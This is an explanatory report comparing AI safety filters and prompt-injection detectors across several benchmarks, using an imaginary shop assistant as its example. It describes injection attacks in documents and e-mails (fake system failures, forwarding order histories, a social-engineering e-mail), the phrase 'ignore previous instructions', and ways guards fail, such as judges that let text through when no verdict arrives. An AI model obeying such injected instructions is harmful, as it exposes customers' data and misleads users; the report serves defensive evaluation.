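With images, the two text-only guards received the same sentence 300 times. Because their input was identical for harmful and harmless requests, the total variation distance was 0, and their detection rate had to equal their false-positive rate. With text, WildGuard caught every harmful request but also blocked 78 of the difficult harmless ones, an inaccuracy that a different threshold or better training might reduce.

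These two guards never received the images, because they have no image input and the software removed the picture before calling them. The zeros alone don't quite prove this, since a guard that received the images and never flagged anything would produce the same row. Zhang and colleagues do not extend the claim to commercial guards whose workings a customer can't inspect. A customer can still run harmless requests through the same route and, if the guard's decision never changes, ask the vendor what the guard receives.

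A company might not notice that its guard cannot read images, because the model behind the guard also refuses requests. Zhang and colleagues could tell the two kinds of refusal apart because a guard that blocks a request replaces the model's answer with a fixed sentence. They put the guards in front of a model called InternVL3 and sent the 100 harmful requests as images. With the multimodal guard, the system refused all 100, and 99 of those refusals came from the guard. With a text-only guard, the system refused 91, and none of the refusals came from the guard. From the totals alone, the text-only guard would look only slightly worse than the multimodal one.

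With Pixtral, a model that refuses less often, 60% of the image requests produced a harmful answer when no guard was used. The rate was almost the same with the text-only guards, at 59% and 61%, but fell to 2% with the multimodal guard.

The guard's share of the refusals also depended on what the evaluators let it read. In another test, WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 text requests that an attacker had disguised, and the models themselves refused another 34 to 44, so the guard's share was between 41% and 45%. When the researchers gave the guard the original, undisguised requests, it blocked 98 of every 100, and its share rose to 99%. No deployed guard would have the original requests, so testing this way can make a guard look far better than it would be in use.

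By contrast, *BrowseSafe++* (2026) found that models missed some injections even when the full injection was in their input. It tested detection on web pages, presenting each page in several forms that all kept the full injection. The detection rate was about 14 to 16 percentage points lower when pages were in Markdown, a simple formatting language. Of the attacks that the model GPT-OSS detected at all, it flagged 18% in only one of three text forms. Checking a page in more than one form might therefore catch more attacks, but it would require more computation and probably cause more false alarms.

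## How much do filters miss outside their own category, and does one general monitor do better?

The shop's four imaginary filters each caught every case of their own threat and few of the others. Results for real filters are less clear-cut. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested several on about 105,000 texts from 18 datasets. About 47% of the texts are attacks, including plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, indirect injections in e-mails, code and tables, injections in tool results, and attempts to make a model reveal a password from its system prompt. The harmless texts include general questions and e-mails from the energy company Enron.

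The table shows the percentage of each kind of text that each filter flagged. The "judge" is an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Fomin asked to label each text safe or unsafe. The "probe" is his own method, a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes a text.

| Kind of text | Llama Guard 3 | Prompt Guard 2 | ProtectAI's detector | Judge | Probe |
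|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 97.4 | 36.7 | 0.0 | 85.8 | 64.7 |
| Jailbreaks | 28.9 | 48.5 | 73.6 | 60.0 | 59.5 |
| Indirect injections | 27.4 | 37.3 | 8.0 | 7.1 | 53.1 |
| Injections in tool results | Could not run | Could not run | No separate figure | 21.5 | 91.5 |
| Password extraction | 15.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 31.8 | 68.7 |
| Harmless texts | 3.0 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 3.7 |

A table like this, with threats as rows and controls as columns, is called a coverage matrix. Llama Guard 3 caught nearly all of the harmful requests but missed almost three in four of the indirect injections.

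Prompt Guard 2's results are harder to interpret. Meta built it to detect attacks, yet it caught about the same share of indirect injections as of plain harmful requests. Its perfect score on password extraction also calls for some caution, because every extraction attempt comes with the same system prompt, which contains a password and forbids the model to reveal it. Prompt Guard 2 reads this system prompt together with the user's message, and the collection has no harmless messages with the same system prompt. A filter could therefore score 100% by flagging the system prompt and ignoring the user's message.

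Two cells have no figure because the input formats of Meta's filters have no place for an agent's tool definitions, a limitation that training on more examples would not fix.

Fomin works for the security company Zenity, so he is comparing his own method with other companies' products. He writes that probes beat Prompt Guard 2 on indirect injections at equal false-positive rates, but a table in his appendix shows the reverse. When he set the probe's threshold to match Prompt Guard 2's false-positive rate of 0.4%, the probe caught 20.5% of the indirect injections and Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3%. At Llama Guard 3's rate of 3.0%, the probe caught 60.4% and Llama Guard 3 caught 27.4%. How these methods rank therefore depends on how many false alarms a company can tolerate. The probe also needs access to a language model's internals, which customers of closed models don't have, although they could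 run a small open model alongside for this purpose.

### Why filters catch some of what they were not built for

Llama Guard 3 flagged 27.4% of indirect injections and 3.0% of harmless texts. A filter that flagged texts at random would flag both at the same rate, so Llama Guard 3 must be responding to something in the injections. Fomin doesn't examine what that is, but the most likely explanation is that some injected instructions are also about harmful subjects.

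The judge caught 85.8% of harmful requests but only 7.1% of indirect injections. It also flagged 4.4% of harmless texts, so it detected injections only slightly better than random flagging would.

A high detection rate outside a filter's category can also mean that the filter flags almost everything. Fomin tested a detector from Deepset that caught 99.8% of harmful requests and more than 99.9% of indirect injections, but it also flagged 82.4% of harmless texts.

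Fomin also measured how much a classifier can learn about one threat from examples of others. He trained his probe without any of the datasets in a given category, then tested it on that category. For harmful requests, accuracy fell to 44.6%, from 71.1% when he left out only one dataset at a time. For indirect injections, it fell only from 62.3% to 61.6%. Injection examples from other sources had therefore helped the probe very little, and most of its success must have come from other kinds of text. Some of that text may have been fairly similar to the injections, because four datasets with mixed attacks stayed in the training data.

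### How scores fall on unfamiliar data

A filter's score depends heavily on where the test examples come from, even within its own category. Developers often train a classifier on most of a dataset and test it on the rest. Fomin compared this with a stricter method, leave-one-dataset-out, in which he trained a probe on every dataset except one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

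He measured the results with the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 with the usual method and 0.912 with the stricter one. Across four language models, the AUC dropped by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

Accuracy fell much more than the average on some datasets. On one dataset of jailbreaks and injected instructions, it was 94.5% when the training data included other examples from the same source and 69.1% when it did not. On another, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The two figures in each pair come from somewhat different samples of the dataset. Results also depended on the language model the probe used. It caught 98.9% of injections in tool results with Llama 3.1 8B and none with a small Qwen model.

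One reason may be that the probe learned to recognise datasets as well as attacks. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless texts, so a classifier that can tell where a text came from can often label it correctly from that alone. A separate classifier named the right dataset 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. But Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts explain the whole drop. Removing the 14 shortcuts he had identified in a related classifier hardly changed that classifier's results, and the drop was still 12.5 points on five datasets that mix attacks with harmless texts. The best of the seven standard remedies he tried improved accuracy by 0.7 points.

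False alarms vary in the same way. When Fomin left the Enron e-mails out of the training data and used the probe's default threshold, the probe wrongly flagged 17.4% of them, compared with 0.4% of a set of general questions and instructions. The shop's assistant reads a lot of e-mail, so the e-mail figure is probably more relevant.

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, found a related problem while building a benchmark of 33 filters and general models from 17 developers. In their first run, a small model from the French company Mistral detected about 97% of the harmful content and won by a wide margin. They doubted this result because they had used a modified Mistral model to write some of the test examples. When they had another model paraphrase those examples, the small model's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. The small model had apparently been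 responding partly to the modified Mistral model's writing style.

Fomin could apply his stricter method only to classifiers he trained himself. He used the commercial and open-source filters as they were, and their makers may have trained them on some of the same public datasets. Llama Guard 3's 97.4% comes from 920 requests in two widely used test sets. Its successor, Llama Guard 4, detected only 70.4% of 1,100 harmful requests that Waibl and colleagues assembled. The versions and the requests both differ, so overlap between training and test data may not account for the whole difference. Still, a buyer should not expect 97% on new traffic.

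### Gaps within harmful content

Filters cover some kinds of harmful content much better than others. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, collected more than 150 policy documents from eight fields, including social media, finance and law. They extracted over 1,000 rules from these documents and used language models to write examples that break each rule, along with harmless examples on the same topics. They tested 19 filters on these examples.

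They report mainly F1 scores, as Wang and Li did for OpenGuardrails. With $P$ for precision (the share of flags that are right) and $R$ for the detection rate, the formula is

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Here the score runs from 0 to 1, and it is low if either part is low.

On examples based on Instagram's rules, the 19 filters had an average F1 score of 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Kang and colleagues used roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, so a filter that flagged everything would score about 0.67, only slightly below the hate speech average. The identity misrepresentation average means that a typical filter misses most cases. For example, a filter with a precision of 0.7 and an F1 score of 0.273 detects about 17% of them.

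The same filter can also do well in one field and fail in another, as these F1 scores show.

| Filter | Cybersecurity | Finance | Private messaging and posts | Rules from the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 0.850 | 0.904 | 0.711 | 0.679 |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 0.835 | 0.585 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| Bedrock Guardrails (Amazon) | 0.802 | 0.641 | 0.391 | 0.283 |
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 0.033 | 0.000 | 0.202 | 0.025 |

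Some of these low scores probably reflect the filters' scope more than their quality. The benchmark by Waibl and colleagues also included Microsoft's filter, which detected 93% of requests for sexual content, 90% of those about self-harm and 7% of those about cyberattacks. The filter was run only once, on 100 requests per category, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. It would do little for a company worried about malware, even though cyberattacks count as harmful content just as sexual content and self-harm do. Amazon's filter is harder to judge from one score, because its customers can add topics of their own.

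F1 scores can also reward guessing. On a test set that is half unsafe, like the one Kang and colleagues used, flagging texts by coin toss would score 0.5. Both versions of Llama Guard 3 that they tested had lower average scores, 0.485 for the one with 1 billion parameters and 0.423 for the one with 8 billion. They concluded that a larger filter is not always better, but the smaller version seems to have been unable to tell safe texts from unsafe ones at all. Its reported detection rates and F1 scores imply a precision of about 0.5 in every field, the same as random flagging would give. The larger version flagged fewer texts, but about 80% of its flags on private messages and posts were right.

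Newer versions of a filter often cover more subjects. Across 23 categories of Instagram's rules, the average F1 score rose from 0.294 for the first Llama Guard to 0.605 for Llama Guard 4. The score for misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692, but misinformation here means a forbidden subject, like hate speech, rather than an error such as the shop's false refund period. The score for hate speech reached 0.777 with Llama Guard 3 but fell to 0.734 with Llama Guard 4.

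Two of the study's authors hold positions at Virtue AI, which sells AI security, but none of its products is among the 19. A more serious limitation is that language models wrote the examples, so real posts and requests may be easier or harder to classify.

### Can one general model judge everything?

If narrow filters leave so many gaps, a company might do better to give the whole job to one capable general model. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) argue for something like this in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, whose title refers to the observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised ones. They asked six general models whether requests were harmful and compared the answers with those of five specialised products. The test included 990 plain requests, some harmless and some borderline, and more than 5,000 versions in disguised wording.

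The general models took the top six places. GPT-4 scored 0.926 on a 0-to-1 measure that combines detection with false alarms, while the best specialised product, NVIDIA's NeMo, scored 0.820. NeMo was running on a general model, GPT-3.5, with a detailed prompt. The lowest-scoring general model, Mistral Large, scored 0.825, so its lead over NeMo was well within the margin of error. All of these models are now old.

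Some of the specialised products did badly on plain harmful requests. ProtectAI's LLM Guard caught none in nine of the eleven categories, and Meta's Prompt Guard caught none in six. But Prompt Guard is built to detect attacks on a model, and an open request for weapon instructions contains none, so the test arguably went outside the filter's scope. Mariaccia and colleagues anticipate this objection, as they designed their test on the assumption that detecting misuse is one general ability rather than a set of separate tasks. That assumption suits a company that will install only one filter and needs it to catch everything, but it is less suitable for judging whether Prompt Guard does what Meta built it to do.

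The general models also had gaps. In a category called "expert advice", they detected between 3% and 30% of the requests, while Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, detected 43% and Llama Guard 4 detected 47%. Each category seems to have had only about 30 requests, so the exact figures are uncertain. The general models probably missed so many because a request for medical or legal advice doesn't sound harmful, even if a policy forbids answering it.

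Mariaccia and colleagues also found that models often answered requests they had labelled harmful when asked about them separately. This happened in up to 30% of cases with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than half with Mistral Large. A general model can therefore be a useful filter even for a copy of itself, because asking it directly whether a request is harmful can catch requests it would otherwise answer.

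The later benchmark by Waibl and colleagues, which shares an author with the 2025 study, found more mixed results. It tests harmful content, jailbreaks and prompt injection separately, and measures delay and cost as well as accuracy. None of its authors works for a company that sells filters. The table shows leading systems from each part of the benchmark.

| Task | System | Type | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Seconds per check | Cost per 1,000 checks |
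|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $0.13 |
| Harmful requests | gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | $0.06 |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 | Free tier |
| Jailbreaks | GPT-5.2 | General | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 | $1.05 |
| Prompt injection | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.6% | 14.4% | 0.21 | Free tier |
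| Prompt injection | PIGuard | Specialised | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 | $0.07 |
| Prompt injection | gpt-oss-120b | General | 69.2% | 2.6% | 2.46 | $0.14 |

For harmful requests, the difference between the two leading systems is not statistically significant. The same is true of harmful answers, where the best specialised and general systems all detected about 94% to 96%. The median specialised filter was about five times as fast as the median general system, which matters for the shop because customers have to wait for every check. Cost depends more on how a company runs the software. Qwen3Guard cost $0.13 per 1,000 requests when it processed them one at a time, and less than half a cent in batches.

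The general models did better on jailbreaks, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. Lakera Guard had the highest detection rate but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. Many of these were ordinary requests worded like jailbreaks, which Waibl and colleagues counted as harmless because they didn't ask for harmful content. A filter that looks for suspicious wording is designed to flag such prompts. Whether that counts as a mistake depends on the company. The shop might be happy to block a customer whose question about a kettle is worded like a jailbreak, but a service for fiction writers probably wouldn't want to block similar requests.

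The choice of harmless examples also greatly affects other detectors' false-alarm rates. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged roughly 31% of the harmless prompts in the jailbreak tests, compared with the 0.4% that Fomin measured on ordinary text. Nearly all of these false alarms came from one dataset, in which every harmless prompt is a variation on the same sentence.

On prompt injection, two specialised detectors, PIGuard and Lakera Guard, beat every general model. PIGuard is the more practical of the two because it wrongly flags far fewer harmless messages. If the shop's assistant received 10,000 messages and 10 of them contained injections, then at the rates in the table PIGuard would catch about nine and wrongly flag about 30 harmless messages. Lakera Guard would catch nine or ten but wrongly flag about 1,440. The general model gpt-oss-120b would catch seven and wrongly flag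 about 260.

These results don't prove that general models are bad at recognising injections, because Waibl and colleagues asked them in every test only whether the text was harmful. An instruction to forward an order history is not harmful in that sense, so a model that answers "no" is correct but still misses the injection. The researchers point this out and say that asking about injection might narrow the gap. Their benchmark also leaves out agents, so the shop can't assume that PIGuard would catch 92% of instructions hidden in web pages.

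A newer general model might not help much either. Waibl and colleagues tested six pairs of models on jailbreaks, with both models in each pair from the same family. In five pairs, the newer or larger model raised fewer false alarms, but in three of those five it also caught fewer attacks. For example, GPT-5.4 flagged 12.5% of the harmless prompts and 86.4% of the attacks, while GPT-5.2 flagged 15.9% and 90.5%.

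### How the question changes the result

Fomin tested how a judge model's results change with the question it is asked. He ran the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with four sets of instructions on about 10,000 texts containing indirect injections or harmless material.

| Instructions to the judge | Injections flagged | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Label the text safe or unsafe | 11.0% | 1.4% |
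| The same task, with indirect injection named as a threat | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| The role of a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

All four rows used the same model and texts, so one product built on this judge could advertise a detection rate eight times as high as another's. Naming the threat doubled the detection rate and reduced false alarms, which suggests the judge had not been treating injections as part of its task. But it still missed three injections in four, so telling a model what to look for does not guarantee that it can find it, at least with a model of this size. Ray's experiment with tool calls, in which only the largest model did well, supports this.

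The 93% in the last row overstates how well the judge works. With these instructions, the judge also flagged 91.1% of the harmless e-mails in one of the injection datasets, so the shop could get much the same result by blocking all its e-mail. The overall false-positive rate is much lower, at 18.9%, because it also covers other kinds of text.

Fomin tried a fifth version, which told the judge to reason before answering. He had to discard it because, on the attacks, the model hit its length limit before reaching a verdict. If the software around a judge lets text through when no verdict arrives, as the software in the *MAS-Guard* study did when a scanner failed, an attacker benefits from anything that keeps the judge from finishing.

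Wording also matters for larger models, and the best wording differs between them. Waibl and colleagues tried a one-line question about harm, a longer prompt in the style of a content policy, and the longer prompt with a list of harm categories. GPT-5.2 was most accurate with the short question, at 93.9%, and fell to 86.1% with the policy-style prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 74.5% with the short question to 84.5% with either of the longer prompts. The researchers used the short question for every general model to keep the comparison neutral, but acknowledge that this understates Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on harmful content.

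A company that wants a general model to check for both harm and injection can ask about them in one prompt or in two. Two prompts make the model work as two separate filters, so the company pays for two checks and waits for the slower one. A single prompt is cheaper, but none of these studies measures whether adding a question about injection makes a model worse at detecting harm.

### The comparison that is missing

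None of these four studies runs one set of filters on all four of the shop's failures. Fomin comes closest, testing harmful requests, jailbreaks and injections in the same collection. His password test involves private data, but it measures whether a filter spots an attempt to obtain the password, not whether it stops the password from leaving. He doesn't test filters on false statements. Mariaccia and colleagues say they left hallucinations out.

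Kang and colleagues include rules about privacy, and Waibl and colleagues have a privacy category, but both test for content that breaks a rule, such as a request for help spying on someone. An order history sent to the wrong customer contains no such request. Waibl and colleagues also ran most specialised filters only on their intended task, so their benchmark can't show how a content filter performs on injections.

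One wider comparison is the AI Guardrails Index, which the vendor Guardrails AI published in 2025. It covers 24 systems and six categories, including jailbreaks, harmful content, personal data and hallucination. Prompt injection is not a separate category, and Guardrails AI's own products top most of the rankings.

The shop could fill in part of its own coverage matrix by running each filter on a few hundred examples of each failure, along with harmless cases that closely resemble them. For the misdirected order history, the harmless cases would be order histories sent to the right customer, and for the 60-day refund, they would be correct statements about refunds. Without these cases, a filter that flags every order history would look perfect.

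## Why does a content filter not stop prompt injection, and how far do injection filters reach?

A content filter checks the subject of a text, and an injected instruction can have any subject. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a platform for comparing defenses, includes four kinds of injected task: sending the user to a phishing site, advertising a product, claiming that a subscription has expired, and faking a system failure. A content filter might catch the phishing, but "tell the user that the database has timed out" contains nothing that a content policy forbids. The assistant should follow that instruction if it comes from the shop's own software, but on the warranty page it is an attack, because the page's author has no authority over what the assistant tells customers.

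### Why developers can't simply separate instructions from data

Older software had a similar problem, called SQL injection. Suppose the shop's website looks up an order by pasting whatever the customer types into a command written in SQL, a database language. Typing an order number returns that order, but an attacker who adds a fragment of SQL after the number may be able to make the database return every order. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the website sends a command with a blank in it and supplies the customer's text separately. The database treats that text only as a value to look up, so any code in it has no effect.

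David C argues that the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous, because language models have no equivalent of the blank. Geng and colleagues write an application's response as

$$R=g(I_t\oplus C),$$

where $I_t$ is the instruction for the user's task, $C$ is the document or web page, $\oplus$ joins the two into one string, and $g$ is the model. The model predicts its next token from the whole string.

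Developers can put marks around the document, or train the model to ignore instructions in the part of the prompt reserved for documents. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods of both types. They make an attack less likely to work, but the marks are still only one part of the input that affects the model's output. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never have a complete remedy. Developers can also keep untrusted text away from any model that can act, but that limits the agent and doesn't help a filter recognise an attack.

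An injection that gets past a filter can affect more than one step, because the text usually stays in the agent's input for the rest of the task. In Wen and colleagues' tests of undefended agents on four-step tasks, 60.5% of attacks succeeded when the injected text arrived in the first step, 15.4% when it arrived in the second and 5.9% in the third. This is a good reason to check a web page before the model reads it.

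### Classifiers that read only the document

Many injection filters are text classifiers trained on attacks and harmless texts. They usually process the document alone, so they can separate documents that resemble known attacks from those that don't. They are less reliable on harmless documents that contain instructions, such as manuals, recipes and the shop's own returns procedure.

In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, Rai (2026) compared several detectors on 659 examples written by a language model. Each example consists of a user's question and a retrieved document, and 311 of the documents contain an attack. Rai also made 120 pairs of documents in which the same sentence is harmless in one document and an attack in the other. For instance, "Delete all previous output" is harmless in a disk utility's manual, but in a news item it is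 probably an attack on the assistant. A detector gets a pair right only if it passes the harmless document and flags the other.

| Detector | View | Attacks flagged | Harmless documents flagged | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of suspicious phrases | Document | 68.8% | 12.9% | 17.5% |
| ProtectAI's classifier | Document | 88.8% | 7.0% | 54.2% |
| Prompt Guard, first version | Document | 90.0% | 69.0% | 9.2% |
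| Llama Guard 3 1B | Document | 43.7% | 45.9% | 26.7% |
| Rai's model | Question and document | 99.4% | 2.6% | 75.0% |

Prompt Guard caught slightly more attacks than ProtectAI's classifier, but it also flagged more than two-thirds of the harmless documents. A shop that used it at this setting would block most of its own policy pages. Llama Guard, the only content filter in the table, flagged harmless documents about as often as attacks. Its small size may be part of the reason, since this version also did badly on harmful content in tests by Kang and colleagues.

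David C warns against blocking phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword them in endless ways.

False alarms matter especially when an assistant reads the open web. Rai cites a survey of 1.2 billion web addresses that found injected instructions on about 11,700 pages, or roughly one in 100,000. A filter that wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless pages would flag about 300 of them for each page with an injection. This ratio would be lower for a company under attack, because attackers can put their text on the pages its assistant is most likely to read.

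### Judges that also read the user's request

A language model acting as a judge can receive the user's request and the document, with a prompt to check whether the document contains instructions that conflict with what the user wants. If a customer asks how to clean a kettle, "empty the kettle and add vinegar" fits the request, but "forward the order history" does not.

Rai's detector is a small judge with half a billion parameters that writes a short explanation before its verdict. It did best in every column of the table, but the test favoured it because the same process produced its training and test examples. The pairs also don't show how much the user's question helped. ProtectAI's classifier never received the question and still got 54% of the pairs right, presumably because the rest of each document gave it enough information. Most of the attacks in the main test were recognisable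 from the document alone, since the small judge still caught 98.7% of them when Rai hid the question. Without the question, it wrongly flagged about 13 of the 342 harmless documents instead of 9.

False alarms from a judge typically involve instructions that are unrelated to the user's request but aren't attacks. For example, the kettle's warranty page might include an instruction to register the product within 30 days, when the customer only asked about returning it. Rai's test contained six ambiguous documents of this sort, too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, and the small judge classified four of them as malicious.

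The judge is also vulnerable to prompt injection, since it reads the attacker's text in the same stream as its own instructions. A detector called DataSentinel uses this vulnerability as a test by giving a model a document and a small task with a known answer, such as repeating a secret code. If the model doesn't repeat the code, something in the document has probably diverted it.

### Probes that look for a change of task

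Probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal numbers (activations) as input, can also check for a change of task. The developer records the activations after the model reads the user's request and again after it reads the document, and the probe classifies the difference. A document that only supplies facts should leave the model's task unchanged, while an injected instruction may add a second one.

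A probe has access to the request, the document and some evidence of how the model has responded to them. It can in principle distinguish an instruction the model is about to follow from one it has only read. It may raise a false alarm when the user wants the model to take its task from a document, as in "follow the steps in this setup guide".

Attention Tracker, another detector that uses the model's internal activity, measures how much attention the model gives to its original instruction as it processes a document. An injected instruction tends to draw some of that attention away.

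Developers without access to a model's internals can check its behaviour for a change of task. Wen and colleagues describe a method called MELON, which runs the agent a second time with the user's request hidden. If the agent still makes similar tool calls, the document probably caused them. Because of the second run, MELON uses more compute than scanning the document.

### How the detectors compare on the same attacks

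Geng and colleagues tested four detectors on 13 sets of tasks, including answering questions, summarising reports and completing code. They put the injected tasks into the documents and used another language model to judge whether the response carried them out. Some attacks stated only the injected task, while others surrounded it with wording from well-known attacks.

When a detector flagged a document, the application returned a refusal. False alarms therefore lowered the score on clean documents, which was 74 out of 100 without a detector.

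| Detector | Score on clean documents | Success of plainly stated attacks | Success of attacks in well-known wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 56% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 72 | 27% | 22% |
| Prompt Guard | 66 | 30% | 25% |
| DataSentinel | 55 | 26% | 12% |
| Attention Tracker | 15 | 0% | 0% |

PIGuard is the most practical of these. It cut the success of plainly stated attacks by about half and lost only two points on clean documents. The well-known wording made attacks more successful against an undefended model, but all three of the other practical or semi-practical options caught those attacks more easily. An attacker facing PIGuard succeeds slightly more often by stating the task plainly.

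Attention Tracker blocked nearly everything, including the users' own work. It scored 0 on two of the three sets that involve answering questions from retrieved passages, and 2 on the third. Geng and colleagues ran every detector with its default settings, so a different threshold might give a more useful result. DataSentinel did poorly on long documents. On a task of finding the right passage in a long text, the score on clean documents fell from 100 to 8.

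Length caused the opposite problem for PIGuard, which stopped few attacks in long documents. On short encyclopedia passages, it reduced the success rate of plainly stated attacks from 86% to 15%. On long government reports, it reduced the rate only from 85% to 80%, and Prompt Guard made no difference. Buyers should therefore test a detector on documents as long as the ones their assistant will read.

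The choice of attacks matters just as much. On two older benchmarks, PIGuard and Prompt Guard both reduced the attack success rate to zero. Geng and colleagues say that older tests often use injected tasks unrelated to the document, such as naming the longest river in the world, which are easier to notice than a false message about an expired subscription. All of these results come from fixed attacks, and attackers who adapt to a particular defense have beaten most published defenses.

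### What developers report about their models

A filter doesn't have to catch every injection if the model behind it ignores most of them. Developers have started to publish how often injections succeed against their models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives results from Anthropic's comparison of its models with rivals' on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan.

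| Model | Attack succeeds on 1 attempt | Attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Not given | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Not given | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Not given | 20.0% |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the new model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every injection test it covers.

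An attacker can usually try more than once, so the second column is closer to the real risk. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on this older model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. The formula would give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The results probably fell below it because some test situations were much harder to attack than others, so extra attempts on those achieved little. A low average for single attempts can therefore hide a few situations in which the model is easy to mislead.

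The type of agent also makes a large difference. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar pattern in OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6. Attacks typed into the chat rarely worked, but attacks that arrived through tools and outside content, which are the relevant ones for the shop, worked more often.

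Later figures are much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. Even if the scenarios were independent and resembled real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

Buyers can't yet fully compare how well different developers' models resist prompt injection. VentureBeat found that Anthropic published results for repeated attempts on Opus 4.8, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks and Google gave no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Independent tests can also produce very different results. Geng and colleagues found that plainly stated injections succeeded 70% of the time against GPT-5 and 31% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those models are older, and many of the injected tasks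 only changed what the model told the user. A model may be more willing to add an advertisement to an answer than to send out someone's private data.

### The dispute over classifying inputs

OpenAI doubts that a filter can recognise the best attacks. In December 2025 it wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by lies and false authority. It adds that "AI firewalls", which sort inputs into malicious and ordinary ones, usually miss fully developed attacks of this kind.

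The post's example is an e-mail that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It reads like a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. Its action items include a statement that the recipient's assistant is authorised to collect an employee's details and submit them to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's e-mails and check every source about a new employee process.

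A classifier that reads this e-mail finds mostly ordinary office language. A judge that also sees the user's request might not do much better, because the request was so broad that the e-mail seems to fall within it. The verdict should depend on whether the company really gave the authorisation, which neither text shows. OpenAI compares the filter's task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The total variation bound also applies, because a genuine colleague could have sent the same e-mail.

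The argument is strong for attacks like this one, but OpenAI doesn't say how common they are or give detection rates for the firewalls it criticises.

A filter can be useful even if some attacks get through. In the agent tests by Geng and colleagues, PIGuard reduced attack success from 42% to 15% on AgentDojo and from 40% to 4% on a newer benchmark, AgentDyn. The tests used fixed attacks, and the results don't include how often PIGuard interrupted harmless tasks. Filters may also give a company warning of an attack. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so a company that logs failed tool calls may notice the early attempts.

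OpenAI says only that defenses can't rely on input filtering alone, which leaves room for this reply. A filter's value then depends mainly on how much damage one successful attack can do. Suppose 100 pages with injections reach the shop's assistant in a year, and PIGuard performs as it did on AgentDojo. Successful attacks would fall from 42 to 15. That prevents most of the harm if each success exposes one customer's order history, but 15 successes are hardly better than 42 if a single one can expose the whole customer database. David C advises companies that can't tolerate the remaining risk to consider whether a language model suits the job.

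### What a perfect injection filter would let through

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines a prompt injection as coming from a third party, who is neither the user nor the AI. Even a perfect filter for such injections would pass a user's request for help with a weapon, or an order history sent to the wrong customer by mistake. Anthropic's results for Opus 5.5 show that a model's resistance to injections and its resistance to harmful requests can change in different directions. In tests as a coding and computer-use agent without extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated, although it matched or beat Opus 5 at resisting injections.

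An attacker can supply false information without using prompt injection. Geng and colleagues placed invented facts in retrieved documents to make a model give a chosen wrong answer. The model did so 81% of the time, both without a defense and with PIGuard. Rai's judge flagged only 2 of 300 such documents, fewer than the same model had flagged before it was trained on injections. Rai treats this as a limit of the detector's scope, which seems right because the documents contain no instructions. If the manufacturer's page gives the wrong warranty period for the kettle, an injection filter should pass the page, and the assistant will probably repeat the mistake to the customer.

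## What stops private data from leaving?

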